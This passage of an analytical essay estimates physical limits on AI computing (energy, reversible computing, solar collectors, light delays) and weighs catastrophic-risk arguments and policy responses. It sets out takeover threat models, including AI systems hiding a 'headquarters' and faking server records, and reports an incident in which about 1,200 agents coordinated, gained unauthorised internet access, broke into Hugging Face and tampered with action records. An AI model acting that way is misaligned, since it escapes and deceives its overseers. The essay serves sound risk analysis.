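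A reversible computer also has to run slowly. In a typical design, the energy lost per step is proportional to speed, so a device that runs ten times slower wastes a tenth as much energy on each step and a hundredth as much per second. The same power supply can then run 100 times as many devices, which together do ten times as much work. Because the developer would have to build 100 times the hardware for a tenfold gain, reversible computing makes sense mainly where machines are cheap and energy is scarce, a situation that cheap replicators could create.

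Errors set another limit. When heat flips a bit, the computer has to find the error, correct it and erase its record of what went wrong. If one step in a million fails, that record amounts to about 2 × 10^−5 bits per step. The computer could be at most about 50,000 times more energy-efficient than one that erases a bit at every step. The developer's estimate leaves out this possible gain because nobody has built a useful large computer that avoids erasing bits.

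### Jacob Cannell's case that biology is near the limit

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who studies neuroscience and machine learning, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that practical computers can't get anywhere near 10^19 FLOP per joule, partly because their bits must be reliable. A bit held with the Landauer energy of about 0.02 electronvolts fails about half the time, because random heat is as strong as the signal. At 0.1 electronvolts, it fails about 1% of the time. He thinks a computer needs about 1 electronvolt per bit to be reliable enough, 50 times the Landauer energy.

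Cannell then argues that moving information also takes energy. In his model, sending a signal uses about one bit's energy per nanometre of wire, or roughly 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), which agrees well with real chips. The brain consists mostly of wiring, and its connections handle graded signals, which take many electrons or ions to represent precisely. From all this, he concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit for its size.

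Yudkowsky estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell calls this a basic error. He also extends his own argument to molecular machinery, saying that cells copy DNA and rearrange matter with nearly the least energy possible, so no future nanotechnology will be much more efficient than biology. If Cannell is right, an AI could gain much less from new hardware than Yudkowsky expects.

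In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the writer DaemonicSigil replied that a computer may need 1 electronvolt to hold a bit reliably, but can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics requires it to lose only 0.02 electronvolts. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with graded signals as the brain does. By this reckoning, multiplying two eight-bit numbers needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analysis.

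Cannell answered in the comments that existing computers do lose all of each bit's energy. Light can carry signals without such losses, but its wavelength is too long for the fine wiring on a chip, and he thought superconducting wires were impractical. Recovering the energy would require a reversible computer, and in 2023 hardly anyone was working on one. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" more consistently.

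Cannell's figure of 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication is about 10^−15 joules, which allows 10^15 multiplications per joule. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's limit for conventional chips, converted to eight-bit numbers, is almost the same. DaemonicSigil's figure of 0.32 electronvolts allows 2 × 10^19 per joule, close to Forethought's figure. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 20 times below Cannell's limit and about 600,000 times below Forethought's. Cannell and Yudkowsky could therefore both be roughly right about the limit each has in mind.

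Cannell's argument fails as a claim about physics, though. Even his model's match with real wires is weak evidence, because the ordinary formula for charging a wire, CLV², gives about the same energy at one volt without relying on Landauer's limit. At a tenth of a volt, the formula gives about 2 femtojoules per millimetre for a typical chip wire, which is below his model's minimum of 10. His argument looks much better as a forecast about the next few generations of chips.

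Physicists who have considered the brain mostly disagree with him too. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected nerve fibres to be very far from the theoretical limit, since a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near that limit. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that nerve fibres may already be close to the physical limit on shrinking neurons, but a computer needn't be made of neurons.

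Cannell has better evidence for cells. Wolpert also considered ribosomes very efficient. By Freitas's figures, living things use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, less than Drexler's 100 megajoules per kilogram of product, so molecular factories might be no more efficient than plants. This hardly matters at first for building computers. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, a tonne of machinery takes 10^11 joules, which the developer's one gigawatt supplies in 100 seconds.

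Several commenters raised a simpler objection, that an AI can use more energy than a brain. A brain uses 20 watts, so one gigawatt could run 50 million machines as efficient as brains. Cannell accepts that AI can surpass people but argues that it would have to do so by adding hardware, which takes time.

### Adding up the energy

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far the world's AI computers could grow by starting with the share of electricity they use. In early 2025, data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and AI used perhaps 10 to 20% of that, so AI's share was 0.1 to 0.3%. That share could rise about 100-fold, to between 10 and 30%. They also estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying the 100-fold and 3,000-fold increases gives a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude.

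AI's starting share has grown since then. Gartner's forecast for all data centres in 2026 comes to an average of 64 gigawatts, about 1.8% of the world's electricity. If AI accounts for between a fifth and a half of that, it uses 13 to 32 gigawatts, or 0.4 to 0.9% of the world's electricity. Its share can then rise only about 30-fold, and the total room for growth is about 100,000-fold. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of 5 orders of magnitude still holds because they had rounded it down from 5.5.

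An increase of 5 orders of magnitude from about 20 gigawatts gives 2 × 10^15 watts, so 10^15 watts is a reasonable round limit for computers on Earth. At 40 watts per square metre, these computers would need 25 million square kilometres of solar collectors, about the area of North America. Collectors a tenth of a millimetre thick would weigh 5 × 10^12 kilograms, or perhaps 10^13 with the computers. The top kilometre of the Earth's land weighs about 40 million times as much as the collectors and computers together, so sunlight and room would run out long before matter.

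Davidson and colleagues add another 9 OOMs for capturing all the light of the Sun. This leaves AI with the same modest share of the energy as before, about 2 × 10^24 watts out of the Sun's 4 × 10^26. Their totals combine software, chips and energy:

| Source of growth | OOMs |
|---|---|
| Better software | 13 |
| Better chips, up to the Landauer limit | 6 |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | 5 |
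| Total on Earth | 24 |
| More chips in space | 9 |
| Total with the whole Sun | 33 |

Forethought later lowered the software figure to 12, which makes the totals 23 and 32. Using the figure of 11 from the developer's table would make them 22 and 31.

These totals start from the power used by all the world's AI, so it would be wrong to add them to one developer's computing power. Adding 5 OOMs to the developer's one gigawatt gives 10^14 watts, a tenth of the limit. The developer could gain 6 OOMs, but only if it also ended up with every other company's share of the energy. Converting the OOMs back into watts makes this mistake easy to find.

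How much arithmetic 10^15 watts would buy depends on which limit computers can reach.

| Computers | FLOP per joule | FLOP/s at 10^15 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Today's chips, useful arithmetic | 10^12 | 10^27 |
| As efficient as a brain | 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Best conventional chips | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Cannell's limit | 10^15 | 10^30 |
| Landauer limit, one erasure per gate | 10^18 | 10^33 |
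| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^34 |

The last row is 13.5 orders of magnitude above the developer's starting point of 10^21 useful FLOP/s. Power contributes 6 of them and efficiency 7.5. Forethought estimates 6.5 for efficiency because it starts from the peak speed of today's chips.

### Taking planets apart

Capturing the Sun's light would take far more collectors than the Earth has room for, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest making them from a planet. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, including building things that copy themselves, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. The size of a job is then no obstacle in itself, given enough time, energy and equipment for making more equipment. They expect self-copying machines within the next few millennia, so they aren't predicting that an AI will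 build these collectors soon.

Lifting all of Mercury's material into space against the planet's gravity would take about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. Sunlight falling on Mercury provides about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, so collectors covering its sunlit side would need more than 300,000 years to gather that much energy. To go faster, the first material lifted would have to become collectors in orbit, which would power the lifting of more material to build more collectors. The Sun's whole output could supply the energy in less than an hour and a half.

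A reader in tmazanec1's forum thread *Intergalactic colonization and the Fermi Paradox* (2015) gives Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate for dismantling Mercury as 31 years from a standing start. Because the growth is exponential, most of the planet would be dismantled in the last year. The reader suspects that this would cause logistical problems, and it surely would, since equipment that had been moving a few mountains a year would have to move most of a planet. A shortage of launch capacity, factory space or anything else needed would probably slow the growth below exponential well before the end.

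Mercury weighs 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms. Musk hopes data-centre satellites will reach 100 kilowatts per tonne. At that ratio, computers made from all of Mercury's material could draw 3 × 10^25 watts, almost a tenth of the Sun's output. Matter and energy in space might therefore run out at similar scales, unless engineers make the collectors much thinner.

### One computer or many

A computer of this size couldn't work as a single fast machine, because no signal travels faster than light. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, which is about one cycle of a typical chip. *Brain Efficiency* puts the distance for electrical signals at roughly 10 centimetres. Nerve signals also travel about 10 centimetres in the time between a neuron's fastest firings, so chips and brains are both about as large as their speed allows.

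Packing the parts closer together would shorten the delays, but the heat would have less surface to escape through. Cannell calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it could lose heat only by radiation. Liquid cooling helps, but the coolant still has to release the heat somewhere. A computer that uses 10^15 watts therefore has to spread over much of a continent or ocean.

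| Size of the computer | Time for light to cross it | How long this seems to an AI thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, 1 kilometre | 3 microseconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Across the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 4 months |

A guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, made the same point about people. A signal can now travel between any two people in at most a seventh of a second, but people spread across space will eventually be too far apart to coordinate.

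The delay matters most for work whose parts must keep exchanging results, and would hardly slow a million separate projects. Suppose a training run needs a million rounds, and after each one every part of the computer must hear from every other part and reply. Signal travel would add about a day and a half to the run if the computer were spread across the Earth, and more than 60 years if it were spread across the Earth's orbit. Engineers could reduce the number of exchanges, or train many separate models, each on parts of the computer that are close together.

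Because of communication delays, a computer built around the Sun would behave more like a civilisation than like one mind, and 10^15 watts of computers on Earth would fall in between. Some estimates divide a planet's total FLOP/s by the FLOP/s a single mind needs, and conclude that one mind could be that many times more powerful. These estimates don't account for the delays.

The time to build the Earth-sized version again depends on the number and length of doublings. Growing from a trillionth of a gram to 10^13 kilograms takes 93 doublings, or 93 weeks at one a week, a rate consistent with collectors a tenth of a millimetre thick. Doubling every day would require thinner collectors or another source of energy. The 93 weeks leave out both the slowdown, if any, as land runs out and the years of work before the first replicator exists.

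| The developer's computers at the limits on Earth, if replicators are possible | Value used | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 10^15 watts | 10^14 to 6 × 10^15 watts |
| Time from the first replicator to that power | 1.8 years | 3 months to 11 years |
| Arithmetic at 10^15 watts | 3 × 10^34 FLOP/s, the Landauer-based ceiling | from 2 × 10^29 FLOP/s with the best conventional chips |

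## What the estimates imply for catastrophic risk

AI could cause a catastrophe long before its computers covered a continent. The catastrophe that Yudkowsky and many others fear is that people permanently lose control of the world to AI systems, or to a small group that commands them. For AI systems to take control by themselves, five things would have to happen:

- Some of them act on aims that conflict with human interests.
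- They become capable enough, or numerous enough, to outmatch people.
- They keep running when people try to switch them off.
- They get hold of weapons, robots or some other means of overpowering people.
- They keep their computers powered and repaired without human help.

The developer's estimates help with judging AIs' ability, numbers and equipment, but not their aims. A Lawfare article about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book treats two separate questions as open: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, and whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

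An AI that killed everyone would lose its electricity once the power plants ran out of fuel or spare parts. According to the forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, such an AI would first need robots to keep the plants running, but could get them without molecular machines.

The most common mistake at this step is to judge the whole risk by one kind of equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that ordinary robots would be enough for a takeover, and an independent 10% chance that molecular machines would be. The chance that at least one would be enough is 55%. If everything else on the list has a 20% chance of happening, the total risk is 11%, and ruling out molecular machines lowers it only to 10%. A writer who rules out nanotechnology and concludes that AI is safe has probably made this mistake. The opposite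 mistake is to list many possible weapons and leave out the other requirements.

### A decisive lead from new technology

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could work out how to build molecular machines, perhaps by Yudkowsky's laboratory route. Self-copying machines would give their first owner a permanent advantage over every rival, human or AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lead of a few months could be enough to secure that advantage.

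Other people would have more time to notice and respond if the self-replicating machines doubled in number more slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a doubling every hour, based on Drexler's designs, so a machine the size of a bacterium could become a tonne of machines within three days. At one doubling a week, this would take more than a year.

Their timetable depends even more on how many rounds of experiments the first machine needs. The developer's central estimate is 100 rounds, which would take 5.5 years. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that intelligent researchers find ways around whatever slows them down most. They cite the Human Genome Project, which used better methods to map most of the genome in its last two years and finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. The example only partly supports them, because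 the project had already run for about 11 years before those last two.

Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's position would remain if molecular machines proved impossible. They say their guess about nanotechnology isn't critical, and the takeover scenario in their book doesn't assume it. They expect a superintelligence to find another technology at least as powerful, or to win without one. This makes their position harder to refute, but nobody can estimate how long an unnamed technology would take to develop.

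Without nanotechnology, their case depends on the software step, because an AI running on existing computers would have to become far more capable than people. The developer's central estimate, with scarce experiments and slow retraining, is a gain of two orders of magnitude in about two years. If the past relationship between compute and ability holds, that gain would add about 30 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Two such jumps might produce a superintelligence if the starting point is AI that can already do all the research at an AI company, but the index can't show whether they would. If software stalled after one order of magnitude, as Erdil and Barnett expect, the argument would be much weaker, since it depends on an AI that can out-think all its opponents.

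### Enough copies

In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without being smarter than people. Using a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for a year. Their number would be equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and they would have skills like those of scientists and software engineers. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

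The developer's figures give a smaller population. The 10^28 FLOP assumed for its training run is enough to run only about 6 million AI workers for a year, and its whole data centre can run 20 million. But if the developer used its hundredfold software gain to run more copies instead of better ones, it could run 200 million to 2 billion workers on the same chips. Karnofsky's figure therefore looks attainable after a moderate software gain, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models.

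People could still switch the computers off, so Karnofsky expects AI systems to look for a safe "headquarters", for example by recruiting human allies to rent property for them or by faking the records of what a company's servers are doing. The need for compute limits how many could hide. At today's efficiency, one megawatt would run 20,000 AI workers, while 300 million would need 15 gigawatts, about the lower estimate of the power used by all the world's AI. A hundredfold software gain would let a one-megawatt site run between 200,000 and 2 million workers, so better software would make a hidden group of the same size harder to find by its electricity use.

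Another objection is that AI systems with different owners would keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that they would not if they sided with each other against people, which his post assumes for the sake of argument. A recent incident makes part of that assumption more plausible. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete security tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board. The agents gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. But they all came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence that AI systems from rival companies would cooperate.

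If expert-level work took a hundred times as much compute as Karnofsky's argument allows, the developer's 200,000 workers would be more like a large company than a rival population. They would need many more computers to threaten the world by numbers alone.

### Enough robots

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes an AI takeover through ordinary industry. Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts superintelligence in early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy around 2029. The United States and China build the robots themselves because each fears falling behind. In the scenario's 2029, everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but trust grows with every week that they don't, until they take over in 2030.

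This schedule depends on how quickly industry can grow. Even if robot factories doubled about once a year, automating most of the economy within two years of superintelligence would be very fast, especially since electricity supply grows slowly at first. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, also on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that if a shortage of compute and factory construction time are both serious obstacles, together they would make the feedback cycle long.

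Slower growth would delay this takeover without ruling it out. *The Industrial Explosion* notes that many routes to takeover depend on new physical infrastructure, so slower construction gives people more time. That time would help only if people used it to test the AI or keep control of the robots. In *AI 2027*, people can see the robots and still keep building them.

People's reactions to a forecast could also cause a catastrophe. Alexander imagines that China might consider attacking American data centres if it expected to reach superintelligence three months after the United States. Because China would be acting on a forecast, a war could begin even if the software loop was about to stall.

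### Slow enough to manage

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They argue that inventing better AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products each have their own speed limit. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each expansion of testing had to be safe.

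Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from using AI in the world. Their position therefore depends on physical and institutional delays rather than on the returns to research. The developer's estimates leave out some of these delays, such as regulation and people's reluctance to change how they work. Chan and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that even AI superior to people in general might not speed up technology much, because of experiments, supply chains and regulation.

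The delays are shortest inside AI companies, where the software loop runs. AI took over most of Anthropic's coding within a year and a half. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own tests, so it didn't depend on customers adopting anything. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

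If the delays did not hold AI back, their forecast of gradual change would be wrong, but their main recommendation would still make sense. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better-protected hospitals and power grids would help against human criminals, and against AI systems too unless those were overwhelmingly stronger.

### How much warning people would get

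Software gains leave few traces outside a company. A developer's AI could become a hundred times more efficient while its data centre stayed the same size and still drew one gigawatt. But nobody could hide the construction needed to supply a thousand times more power.

| Change | Central time | Range | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold software gain | 2 years | 1 to 6 years | Company staff, and outsiders only if the company reports it |
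| First replicator | 5.5 years | 10 weeks to 80 years | Laboratory staff and suppliers |
| Thousandfold growth in power | 10 years | 2.5 to 20 years | Anyone with satellite images or electricity statistics |

More people would be involved as self-improvement became more visible. Forethought expects that whoever owns the chips and algorithms would control a software explosion, most likely in the United States and possibly within one company. Once growth required better chips, firms in countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands would gain influence. Once it required more factories, countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would gain influence too. More governments could then object to a dangerous project, but any agreement to limit it would also need the support of more governments.

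Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, after which further progress has to wait for industry. The developer's central estimates are closest to this scenario. People might miss the software gain while it happened, but they would then have years to respond. In Forethought's "rapid" scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in building hardware. New factories would be a late warning in that case, because the AI directing their construction would already be far more capable than people.

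Company reports would have to be frequent to help in the rapid case. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance that progress will run at more than ten times today's pace for a year. At that speed, a quarterly report would cover more than two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

People may also see a danger and still not act in time. Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people may go quickly from waiting to fighting once they see a chance to win together. Some defences are slow even with a warning. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines.

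### Reporting, pacing and pausing

Since an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare. They propose that companies regularly report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, how people supervise the AI and what has gone wrong. Companies would also report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI workers, which would improve estimates of the returns to research. Chan and colleagues say existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to measure.

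They also suggest that independent auditors either test systems before a company uses them internally or work inside the company. They base this proposal on the American regulators of nuclear power and banks.

Governments could slow an intelligence explosion by setting safety conditions for continued development and limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could also prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and require some systems to run on networks cut off from the internet. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share information about incidents and develop ways to verify agreements.

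Chan and colleagues designed these proposals mainly for a software explosion, and some would need changes if growth moved into physical industry.

| Proposal | During software growth | If growth moves to factories, power plants and laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on research automation | The main source of warning | Useful only if they also cover chips, robots and laboratory work |
| Auditors inside AI companies | Useful | Useful, but they would miss chip makers and robot factories |
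| Options to pause work in data centres | Useful while research needs large data centres | Useful while AI directs the work from known data centres |
| Networks cut off from the internet | Useful for tests and research | Little use for AI that has to control distant machines |
| Agreements between countries | Hard to verify | Easier to verify, but more countries must join |
| Emergency plans and medical defences | Useful if ready in time | Useful, probably with more time to prepare |

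A limit on capabilities would be the hardest to enforce, because estimates of software progress differ so widely that a company and its regulator could honestly disagree about whether the company had broken the limit.

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits, including new medical treatments, and the power to slow it could be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. They also note that AI could speed up safety research, so a broad pause might delay some of that research.

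Kapoor and Narayanan object most strongly to government action that restricts companies before any harm has occurred and bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that keeping advanced AI out of the wrong hands is a brittle defence, because rivals can match the leading systems within months and cheaper training could make the restrictions ineffective. An explosion would make the lag more important, since at ten times today's pace, a rival four months behind would lack progress that now takes more than three years. But it would also reduce the compute needed for training. After a hundredfold software gain, a model that once took 10^28 FLOP would take 10^26. A developer with the new algorithms and only ten megawatts could train it in under four months, so pausing a few large data centres would no longer be enough.

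These objections apply much less to reporting. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency and auditing among the measures that people on both sides of the debate support, although when they wrote, they had seen no concrete action on them from the US federal government.
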